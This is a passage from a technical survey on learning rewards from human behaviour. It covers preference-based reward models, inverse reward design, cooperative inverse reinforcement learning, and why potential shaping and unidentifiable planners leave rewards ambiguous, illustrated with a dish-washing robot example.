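so if people only ever compare answers to the same prompt, no number of comparisons can determine $f$.

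Rafailov and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is harmless for the training step. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the starting model and $\kappa$ the strength of the penalty for leaving it. The best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\kappa)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Adding $f(x)$ to the scores multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels. Rafailov and colleagues then solve this equation for the score:

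$$r(x,y) = \kappa \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \kappa \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison of answers to the same prompt. One can therefore fit the language model directly to the human choices, without a separate reward model. The remaining term is related to the log-probability reward that fits any behaviour, but it causes no problem here because the model answers once and there are no later states to plan for.

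The offset does matter when someone compares scores across prompts, for example to keep only the best answers from a mixed batch. *Poolwise* (2026) evaluates reward models for this kind of selection, and measures how the average scores from seventeen released models differ between long and short prompts. A gap could mean that the answers to one group are better, or it could come entirely from $f$. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work shifted the scores to average zero for every prompt. With that normalisation, the average answer to a medical question gets the same score as the average limerick, even if one is better than the other.

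A reward model can also learn to score a trait that merely accompanies quality. If the better answers in the data are usually longer, for example, a score for length fits the choices nearly as well as a score for quality. More varied comparisons could separate length from quality, but they could never determine the offset. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to solve this problem by splitting the reward model's internal representation in two. They compute the score from one part and train the other to be useless for predicting preferences. The resulting scores were less sensitive to length and flattery.

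### A supplied reward as evidence

Sometimes a person supplies a reward directly, by pressing a button or writing a formula. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave rewards and punishments according to how well the robot did relative to their expectations. So instead of taking the numbers at face value, which would be simplest, they model +1 as the person choosing what the robot did, and −1 as the person choosing what they had expected it to do.

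Suppose she expected the dish robot to clear and then wash, but it clears and then leaves the kitchen, and she gives it −1. Under both "dishes" and "running costs", the robot fell short of her expectation by 0.9, so the −1 has probability 0.71 under both and can't distinguish between them. A learner that treated the −1 as a direct measurement of utility would rule out "dishes", because no action has a utility of −1 under it.

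*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to a whole reward function. In its example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly, and the reward favours dirt paths over grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass. It doesn't occur to her that the robot might meet lava, so the reward has no penalty for lava, and a robot that maximises it literally may drive straight through.

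Inverse reward design treats the formula as evidence about the reward Alice intended. The assumption is that she is likely to write a formula to the extent that it leads to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment she had in mind. If $\tilde w$ are the weights she wrote, $w^*$ the intended ones and $\tilde M$ the training environment,

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^* \cdot \phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big).$$

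The expectation is the intended reward a robot would earn in training by following Alice's formula. Suppose two candidates for $w^*$ are identical except that one includes a penalty of 100 for lava. No route on the training map crosses lava, so each route has the same total under both candidates, and Alice's formula is equally probable under either. Her formula therefore doesn't change the robot's prior belief about lava, even though it is one of the two candidates.

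The proportionality sign omits a sum over all the formulas Alice could have written. As in Bayesian IRL, this sum prevents a candidate from gaining support just by making every trajectory more rewarding. The sum takes a lot of computation, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use a shortcut. The robot computes how it would behave in training under Alice's formula, treats that behaviour as $\beta$ demonstrations from Alice, and runs maximum entropy IRL on them.

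Inverse reward design is the closest of these methods to learning from a reward signal, since in both cases the learner receives a reward and treats it as evidence about something else. But it uses Alice's numbers only through the behaviour they produce, so it inherits much of IRL's ambiguity, including the inability to detect a constant added to every reward. A learner that receives a faithful signal in each state can detect such constants, though it lacks the warning that Alice's robot gets from knowing the training environment, which shows where her formula is unreliable.

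In the experiments, the training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Robots that used inverse reward design mostly avoided the lava, unlike robots that followed the formula literally. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements for each cell. The method still helped, but it did much worse when Alice's formula relied on a terrain classifier that had not been trained on lava.

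These robots also planned cautiously. They sampled many candidate rewards from the posterior and maximised the worst case, because maximising the expected reward is the same as planning with the average candidate. Under the worst-case rule, adding a constant to one candidate can again change the robot's choice. Suppose route A is worth 10 under one candidate and 1 under another, while route B is worth 4 and 2. The worst case is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the robot takes B. Adding 5 to both routes under the second candidate doesn't change which route is better under that candidate, but the worst cases become 6 and 4, and the robot takes A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that "rewards are not absolute, they are relative", and measure every candidate against a common reference. The reference that worked best was the typical behaviour in training.

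A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Further evidence from the designer could help. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate formula for each environment, and the method combines the formulas as independent evidence about one intended reward. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the machine proposes new environments and the designer writes a formula for each.

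### A shared objective that only the person knows

The methods so far assume that the person's behaviour doesn't depend on what the robot will learn from it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) drop this assumption in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that making a cup of coffee efficiently is an inefficient way to teach someone to make coffee, because a good teacher would also show where the spare beans are.

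Cooperative IRL is a game with two players, a person and a robot, who share one reward function, $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$. The person knows the parameter $\theta$, and the robot has only a prior over it. Because the robot's payoff is the person's reward, it learns to bring her coffee when she wants some, rather than to want coffee for itself. The robot's policy can depend only on past states and actions, so it can't use the payoff as a reward signal to learn from. It has to learn about $\theta$ from what the person does, which can give evidence about states that neither of them is in.

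In the standard example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that expects people to act this way would conclude that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

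In general, making two staples leads to a total reward of $92(1-\theta)$, and making one of each leads to 51. One of each is therefore better than two staples when $\theta$ is above 41/92, about 0.446, and by symmetry it is better than two paperclips when $\theta$ is below 51/92, about 0.554. Someone who ignores the robot makes one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. So if the robot sees a person make one of each, it should infer that $\theta$ is 0.5 if the person is ignoring it, but only that $\theta$ is between about 0.446 and 0.554 if the person is teaching it. The robot doesn't need a more precise estimate in this case, because making 50 of each is its best choice throughout that range.

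Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot learned by maximum entropy IRL, and it did better after demonstrations chosen to be instructive than after ones that earned the most reward. It learned best when it assumed the person was moderately reliable, because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing, and one that expects perfect behaviour is left with many reward functions that would produce the same path.

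The optimal solution requires both players to follow a plan agreed in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is infeasible with real people. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) showed how to solve the game with exponentially less computation and allowed for people who are not fully rational. The robot still needs the right model of the person, including what she believes about the robot.

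### When the total matters in a curved way

All these methods score an option by its expected total reward. But someone with €1,000 in her pocket may take a gamble on €150 or nothing over a certain €50, and refuse the same gamble when she has no money. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, model this by applying a utility function to the total. The person chooses a policy that maximises

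$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,U\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big)\Big],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and $U$ is continuous and strictly increasing. A concave $U$ makes her averse to risk and a convex one makes her seek it. Lazzati and Metelli assume that the observer already knows the rewards and needs to find only $U$. They set $U(0)=0$ and $U(H)=H$, which removes the free choice of zero and unit.

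In their example with two steps, the person picks an action whose total is 2 with probability 0.1, 1.5 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.4. The alternative would have given 1.5 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. Her choice has the lower average, 1.35 against 1.40, so she can't be neutral about risk. Given $U(2)=2$, it implies

$$0.2 + 0.5\,U(1.5) + 0.4\,U(1) \ge 0.8\,U(1.5) + 0.2\,U(1),$$

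or $U(1.5) \le \tfrac{2}{3}(1+U(1))$. Many utilities satisfy this. One has $U(1)=0.5$ and $U(1.5)=0.9$, and another has $U(1)=1.5$ and $U(1.5)=1.6$. Offered a certain 1 or an even chance of 0 or 2, a person with the first utility would gamble and a person with the second would not.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that whenever behaviour comes from a single environment, two utilities that explain it equally well can lead to entirely different optimal policies after the transition probabilities or the rewards change. Behaviour in a deterministic environment gives no information about the utility $U$, since every increasing utility is highest for the largest total reward. But knowing all the optimal policies for every possible set of transition probabilities and rewards would determine $U$ completely.

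They also asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step problem with monetary rewards. Ten people's answers depended on how much they had already collected. A reward for each state and action can't explain this unless the state includes the running total. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that even a learner that identifies every reward correctly may not have learned how much the person values a given total.

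### What each method leaves open

The entry for comparisons in the table below uses a result from Skalse and colleagues for noisy choices between whole trajectories.

| Method | Datum | Observation model | Ambiguity left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory comparison | Which of two trajectories the person prefers | Softmax over total reward | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state; rewards for transitions that are never reachable |
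| Physical correction | A push | Softmax over the trajectories that possible pushes would produce | Whatever those trajectories share, such as the goal |
| Off switch | Pressing it or not | Softmax over stopping and continuing | A constant per step, if a stopped robot still incurs it |
| Reward and punishment | +1 or −1 | Softmax over the actual and the expected trajectory | A constant per step, if both trajectories have the same length |
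| Bradley–Terry reward model | The preferred answer to a prompt | Logistic function of the score difference | Any function of the prompt |
| Inverse reward design | A hand-written reward function | Softmax over the intended reward it earns in training | Rewards for anything absent from training; added constants |
| Cooperative IRL | The person's actions in a shared task | A policy that takes the robot's learning into account | Objectives that would lead the person to act identically |
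| Utility over returns | A policy, with the rewards known | Maximisation of expected utility | Every increasing utility that makes the policy optimal in that environment |

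## Rewards that no amount of behaviour can tell apart

Suppose an observer watches an agent forever and knows everything except the reward: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the correct behavioural model. Any ambiguity that remains is one that no amount of observation can remove. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) describe in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, if the agent keeps returning to every state and sometimes tries every action there, the share of visits on which it picks each action converges to its policy. Once the observer knows the policy, further observation adds no information.

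The question predates IRL, since Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost from the controls that minimise it.

### Four ways to change a reward

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. An agent that always picks the best action behaves as before, because every return grows in proportion, but a softmax agent's behaviour changes. Doubling the "dishes" rewards widens the gap between the robot's action values from 1 to 2, and the probability of clearing rises from 0.73 to 0.88. An observer can therefore infer the scale of the reward from noisy behaviour, but only if they already know how noisy the agent is. The noise level is the temperature $\lambda$, the reciprocal of the reliability $\eta$ in the softmax rule (and unrelated to the penalty weight in Ng and Russell's linear programme). As *Efficient Inference for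 Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* notes, behaviour does not identify scale and temperature separately, so researchers usually set the temperature to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units.

A *constant shift* adds the same number to every reward. "Running costs" is "dishes" shifted by −2.

*Potential shaping* gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, which can be any number, and changes the reward to

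$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The reward here may depend on the current state, the action and the next state $s'$. If every state has the same potential $k$, shaping subtracts $(1-\gamma)k$ from every reward, so a constant shift is a special case of shaping. With a discount factor of 0.9, a potential of 20 in both rooms turns "dishes" into "running costs".

"Running costs" is no longer a shaped version of "dishes" if the house has an off switch. Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in any state where the process has ended. With a potential of 20 in the two rooms and 0 after shutdown, shaping subtracts 2 from the reward for each ordinary step but 20 from the reward for pressing the switch. "Running costs" doesn't include that 20-point deduction.

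*Redistribution over next states* changes the rewards for an action's individual outcomes but keeps their average the same. Suppose clearing the dishes takes the robot to the kitchen nine times in ten and otherwise leaves it in the hall. A reward of 1 in either case has the same average as a reward of 5.5 for reaching the kitchen and −39.5 for staying in the hall, since $0.9 \times 5.5 - 0.1 \times 39.5 = 1$. A transition that never happens has no weight in the average, so its reward can be anything. Redistribution is impossible if the reward can depend only on the state and action.

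Potential shaping can make a reward unrecognisable. In the original house, where clearing always leads to the kitchen, let the hall have potential 0 and the kitchen −5:

| State | Action | Next state | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward | Original action value | Shaped action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Wait | Hall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Hall | Clear dishes | Kitchen | 1 | −4.5 | −3.5 | 10 | 10 |
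| Kitchen | Wash | Kitchen | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 15 |
| Kitchen | Leave | Hall | 0 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

After shaping, the gap between the two action values is still 1 in each room, so a perfect agent still clears and washes, and a softmax agent at temperature 1 still chooses each of those actions with probability 0.731. But anyone reading the shaped rewards would think the household disliked having its dishes cleared and wanted the robot out of the kitchen.

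Washing is better than leaving, even though leaving gives a reward of 5 and washing only 1.5, because a robot that leaves loses 3.5 when it returns. Leaving and returning gives $5 - 0.9 \times 3.5 = 1.85$ over two steps. Washing twice gives $1.5 + 0.9 \times 1.5 = 2.85$, which is 1 more, and both routes end in the kitchen.

### Why shaping leaves behaviour unchanged

Potential shaping began as a way to help learning agents. Designers often add small rewards for progress so that an agent doesn't have to find a distant goal by chance, but these rewards can backfire. Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) quotes Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance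 Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. If the bonus for each move is a difference in potential, the agent loses whatever it gained by approaching the goal when it moves away again, so circling earns nothing.

The proof starts from the Bellman equation for the original reward, with the expectation taken over the next state:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

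Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)}_{R'(s,a,s')} + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big].$$

Now write $\hat Q(s,a)$ for $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The equation becomes

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\Big],$$

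which is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. With a discount factor below 1 it has only one solution, so $\hat Q$ must be the optimal action value under $R'$. Shaping has lowered the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. The best action is still the best, and by the same margin.

Klassen points out that the action values of any fixed policy shift in the same way, so a policy that is nearly optimal under one reward is also nearly optimal under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the soft action values of the maximum entropy model.

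The shaping terms can also be treated as a reward by themselves. In the dishes example they are 0 for waiting, −4.5 for clearing, 0.5 for washing and 5 for leaving. From the hall, waiting forever earns 0, and clearing once then washing forever earns $-4.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 0$. From the kitchen, every policy earns 5. An agent with this reward would be indifferent between all policies, just as it would be under Ng and Russell's all-zero reward, so adding these terms to another reward can't change any decision. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for tasks of fixed length, shaping terms are the only rewards under which no action is ever better than another.

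Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that apart from positive scaling, any change to the reward that isn't potential shaping can make the agent learn a suboptimal policy in some environment. This limits a designer who wants a guarantee that holds in every environment, but an observer of one known house faces far more ambiguity about the reward. For instance, if the rewards for clearing and washing stay at 1, the reward for waiting drops to −100 and the reward for leaving rises to 0.99, clearing and washing are still optimal, even though this change is neither scaling nor shaping.

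The ideal potential for speeding up learning is the optimal value $V^*$. Shaping with it makes the optimal value of every state zero, so the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. In the dishes example, the shaped reward is 0 for clearing and washing and −1 for waiting and leaving. Nobody knows $V^*$ in advance, but an estimate can be enough. Ng and colleagues used a grid where each attempted move succeeded 80 per cent of the time and each step had a reward of −1. They estimated $V^*$ as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and using this estimate as the potential substantially reduced learning time. Shaping also makes it harder for an observer to infer the reward, because an agent that plans far ahead under one reward can behave exactly like an agent that never needs to plan under another.

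### Every reward that fits a noisy agent

So far we know that shaping is invisible in behaviour, but not whether anything else is. Cao and colleagues settle this for the maximum entropy model, in which the agent values its own randomness in proportion to $\lambda$. Its policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\lambda}\right), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

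where $Q$ and $V$ are the soft values. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. The observer knows $\pi$ but not $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that any function $v$ can take its place, so that the rewards consistent with the policy are exactly those of the form

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a].$$

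The first term contains everything the behaviour reveals. It is closest to zero for the actions the agent chooses most often, and the temperature converts log-probabilities into units of reward. The second term, $v(s)$, is the value of being in the current state, which the observer can choose freely. The third subtracts the discounted average value of the next state. If being in the kitchen is worth more, then clearing the dishes must be worth less, or the robot would clear them more often than it does. The robot's choices depend only on the sum of the two, so they can't show whether it likes clearing the dishes or what comes afterwards.

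To see that any $v$ works, substitute the formula into the soft Bellman equation and try $v$ as the solution:

$$\lambda \log \sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]}{\lambda}\right) = \lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{v(s)/\lambda} = v(s).$$

The last step uses the fact that the probabilities in each state sum to 1. There can't be a second solution. If $V$ were one, the difference $g = V - v$ would satisfy

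$$e^{g(s)/\lambda} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[g(s')]/\lambda}.$$

In the state where $g$ is largest, the right-hand side is at most $e^{\gamma g_{\max}/\lambda}$. So $g_{\max} \le \gamma g_{\max}$, which is impossible if $g_{\max}$ is positive. The same argument in the state where $g$ is smallest shows that $g$ is never negative. Therefore $g$ is zero everywhere, and $v$ produces the observed policy.

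In the dishes example the soft value of each room under the true reward is $10\ln(1+e)$, about 13.13. It exceeds the ordinary value of 10 because this agent counts randomness as a benefit. At temperature 1, four choices of $v$ give these rewards:

| Reward | $v$(hall) | $v$(kitchen) | Wait | Clear | Wash | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0 | 0 | −1.31 | −0.31 | −0.31 | −1.31 |
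| Dishes | 13.13 | 13.13 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Running costs | −6.87 | −6.87 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Shaped dishes | 13.13 | 18.13 | 0 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

The first row is the reward that restates the policy, and the formula shows that every other reward fitting the behaviour is a shaped version of it, with potential $-v$. Moving from one row to another means choosing two numbers, and the recorded behaviour gives no evidence about either.

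Cao and colleagues explain the count by comparing unknowns with observations. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ free, one for each state. For the robot, there are four unknown rewards and the policy supplies two numbers, so two remain free. For a grid with 1,000 cells and four moves, there are 4,000 unknown rewards and the policy supplies 3,000 numbers.

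### The same reward in a different house

All four rewards in the table lead to the same behaviour in the house where the observer inferred them. Suppose someone then rearranges the house so that clearing the dishes leaves the robot in the hall. Under the true reward, "dishes", the robot should clear forever, which is worth 10. Under the shaped reward, clearing earns −3.5 and waiting earns 0. Both now lead back to the hall, so the best policy is to wait forever, which is worth 0 under the true reward. A softmax agent with the true reward would clear 73 per cent of the time, but an observer using the shaped reward would predict 3 per cent.

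The −3.5 combined a reward of 1 for clearing with −4.5 for moving from the hall to the kitchen. The robot no longer moves to the kitchen, but the −4.5 is still in the table. In general, a shaped reward with potential $\Phi$ makes clearing better than waiting in the new house by

$$1 + 0.9\,[\Phi(\text{kitchen}) - \Phi(\text{hall})].$$

The robot therefore waits whenever the kitchen's potential is more than 1.11 below the hall's. The "Running costs" reward avoids this because its potentials are equal. The log-probability reward also avoids it, but only because its kitchen potential happens not to be that far below the hall's.

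The theorem of Ng and colleagues covers every environment because their shaping term depends on where the agent actually goes. If we recalculate the term for a robot that stays in the hall, it is $0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 0$, and clearing has a reward of 1 again. We can do this only if we know which part of the −3.5 was shaping. The observer never saw the robot clear the dishes and stay in the hall, so the old data allow the reward for that transition to be 1, −3.5 or anything else.

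Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution makes this problem general. For any average rewards assigned to the actions whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the old environment perfectly and has those averages in the new one. In the version of the house where clearing succeeds nine times in ten, the rewards of 5.5 and −39.5 average 1, as they should. If wear on the wheels reduces the success rate to eight in ten, they average $0.8 \times 5.5 - 0.2 \times 39.5 = -3.5$, and clearing again looks like a mistake.

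In this example, two rewards had to differ by 45 to exploit a change of one in ten. A smaller change would require more extreme rewards, and the theorem sets no limit on their size. Someone with independent reason to think that all the rewards were moderate in size could therefore trust an inferred reward after a slight change. The theorem also relies on rewards that can depend on the next state. Ruling out such rewards prevents redistribution, but $v$ is still arbitrary, and that was enough to stop the robot clearing the dishes.

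Cao and colleagues think it matters which reward is the true one because of such changes. They cite the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when government policy does, so a model fitted to behaviour under the old policy can mislead under the new one. A reward chosen arbitrarily from those that fit the behaviour can mislead in the same way, unless the observer has further data, such as data on the same agent in a sufficiently different environment.

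### Which data leave less open

Skalse and colleagues rank sources of data by how much they leave undetermined about the reward. One source is no more ambiguous than another if any two rewards that can't be told apart using the first also can't be told apart using the second. Each row below leaves undetermined everything that the row above it does, and more. "Whole trajectories" are infinitely long and begin in one of the environment's starting states.

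| Unlimited data | What remains free |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons between pieces of trajectory of any length | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Total rewards of whole trajectories | Shaping with zero potential at every start; rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons between whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every start; rewards for unreachable transitions |
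| Recordings of a noisy-rational agent | Any shaping; redistribution; rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Recordings of an optimal agent | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states it visits |

The two models of noisy-rational choice, one using ordinary action values and the other soft ones, leave exactly the same ambiguity.

Starting states matter because of how the shaping terms add up. Along a trajectory, the potential added on entering each state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, until only the first one is left:

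$$G' = G - \Phi(s_0).$$

Suppose every recording of the dish robot starts in the hall. The hall's potential in the shaped reward is 0, so each trajectory has the same total as under "dishes". For example, clearing the dishes and then washing forever earns $-3.5 + 0.9 \times 15 = 10$ under the shaped reward, the same as under "dishes". Someone who knew the exact total for every possible trajectory still couldn't tell these two rewards apart. They could rule out "running costs", under which that trajectory earns −10, but not by only comparing whole trajectories with each other, since "running costs" lowers every total by 20. If some recordings start in the kitchen, their totals distinguish the shaped reward from "dishes", because they are 5 higher under the shaped reward. A single step can also distinguish them, since clearing the dishes earns 1 under "dishes" and −3.5 under the shaped reward.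 A faithful reward signal would show this difference too.

Perfect behaviour is at the bottom of the table, below noisy behaviour, because a perfect agent never shows how close the second-best action was to the best. A softmax agent makes mistakes more often when less depends on them, so the frequency of its mistakes measures the gap. If it made mistakes at a fixed rate whatever the stakes, they would carry no information.

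The same applies to comparisons. If people always prefer the better trajectory, their choices reveal only the order of the trajectories. A robot may know that half-washed dishes are worse than a clean kitchen and better than smashed crockery, but not whether to risk smashing the crockery for a chance of a clean kitchen. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons can be too ambiguous to determine an optimal policy when actions have uncertain outcomes, though noisy ones are sufficient. They warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. An observer with the wrong model of people's mistakes will still infer how much better one trajectory is than another, but the estimate will be wrong.

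Some sources cannot be ranked against each other because each reveals something the other misses. A table of exact action values would reveal any shaping, since the kitchen values of 15 and 14 in the shaped example differ from the original 10 and 9. It would not reveal redistribution, because an action value contains only the average over next states. Total rewards reveal redistribution among reachable transitions but not shaping that is zero at the start. Using both sources narrows down the reward more than using either alone. Within one environment, however, most sources leave similar things undetermined.

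Under Skalse and colleagues' test, the ambiguity that remains in the reward is harmless if it doesn't affect the purpose at hand. Someone who wants an optimal policy for the house where they collected the data can use any row of the table. But the robot's behaviour can't show whether it is better off in the kitchen than in the hall, because the two rooms have equal values under "dishes", while the kitchen's value is 5 higher under the shaped reward.

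The optimal policy and both kinds of noisy-rational policy are calculated from action values, so they leave the reward at least as ambiguous as action values do. If rewards can depend on the next state, no amount of behaviour from these policies guarantees a good policy after the transition probabilities change, as they would in a different house.

### Continuous states and places nobody visits

Cao and colleagues, like Skalse and colleagues, work with finite lists of states and actions. A robot arm has joint angles that vary continuously, and the chance of visiting any exact position is usually zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to such spaces, for maximum entropy agents and tasks of fixed length. They ask when adding a function $h$ to the reward leaves the distribution of trajectories exactly as it was. The answer is that $h$ must be the sum of two parts:

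$$h_t(s,a) = \underbrace{\psi_t(s) - \mathbb{E}[\psi_{t+1}(s') \mid s,a]}_{\text{potential shaping}} + \underbrace{n_t(s,a)}_{\text{zero wherever the agent goes}}.$$

The potential $\psi_t$ may change with time and is zero after the last step. There is no discount factor because the task ends. The second part, $n_t$, can take any bounded values on state-action pairs that the agent encounters with probability zero.

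The set of unvisited pairs doesn't depend on the reward. Under any bounded reward, a maximum entropy agent has some chance of taking each kind of action, so all such agents can reach the same places from the same start. If a locked door keeps the dish robot out of the cellar, its behaviour is no evidence about what the household wants done there, however long it is observed. Knowing what the robot would do if someone carried it down to the cellar would restrict the rewards there too, and potential shaping would be the only ambiguity left.

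Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also examine how these invisible changes affect fitting a reward from a finite number of demonstrations. They take a reward that is a weighted sum of features and measure how sharply the fitting loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. The loss is completely flat in the directions that amount to shaping or to changes in unvisited places, and curved in all others. In the curved directions, the squared error in the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ recorded trajectories, even if the demonstrations don't cover every state. For the commuter who chooses between the motorway and the back roads, ten times as many mornings would cut the squared error in the difference between the two weights to about a tenth. Raising both weights by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so extra mornings don't help determine their overall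 level.

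## Separating what an agent wants from how it thinks

Everything so far has assumed that the observer has the right behavioural model. The dish robot's observer, for instance, knew that the robot chose actions by a softmax rule and how reliably it picked the better one. Nobody knows the corresponding rule for people, whose mistakes are often systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found that an observer who doesn't know the rule can't rule out any reward function from behaviour alone.

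### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's behaviour as the result of two unknowns, her reward function $R$ and her planner $p$. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so her policy is $\pi = p(R)$. The planner covers everything between wanting something and acting on it, including skill, bias and forgetfulness. They also assume that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so the problems that follow don't come from a shortage of data.

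The observer has to work backwards from $\pi$ to the pair $(p,R)$. But every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because one possible planner returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. In Bayesian terms, the probability of the policy under a given reward is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

and the observer can't compute this without a prior $P(p)$ over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can by itself establish how they ought to be.

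Take a woman who loses a game of chess. She defends well for thirty moves, then overlooks a combination, and her opponent checkmates her. Most people would say that she wanted to win and made a mistake. To state the alternatives, we need three simple planners. A greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, an anti-greedy planner picks the one with the lowest, and an indifferent planner ignores the reward and always returns the same policy. We also need the negative of a planner, $-p$, which does with any reward what $p$ would do with the opposite reward, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. All five pairs below produce exactly her moves, in this game and in any other position she might face:

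| Planner | Reward | Account of the game |
|---|---|---|
| $p$: competent, but misses long combinations | Winning | She blundered once |
| $-p$ | Losing | Her good moves were the blunders |
| Greedy | 1 for the move she would make in each position, 0 for any other | She made no mistakes |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for the move she would make, 0 for any other | Every move was a mistake |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Nothing she did mattered to her |

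Her behaviour rules out some pairs of planner and reward. A perfect planner who wanted to lose as quickly as possible, for example, would not have defended well for thirty moves. But her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward, because each one can be paired with a planner that would produce the same moves. Watching her in other environments doesn't help either, since someone with planner $-p$ and reward $-R$ behaves the same way in every environment as someone with $p$ and $R$.

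### Why the simplest explanation is the wrong one

When too many explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. If the shortest program for the chess player's policy is a million bits long, a program for any pair that fits must be about that long or longer, because adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns it into a program for the policy. The greedy, anti-greedy and indifferent pairs come close to this minimum, since each consists of the policy and a few lines of code.

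The intended pair probably needs more, because it has to specify which of her moves were mistakes and how serious each one was, and a list of her moves doesn't contain that information. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture, because a proof would require a formal definition of a reasonable account of human error, and such a definition would already solve most of the problem. They support it with examples, including an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include the size of the effect for each product and each person.

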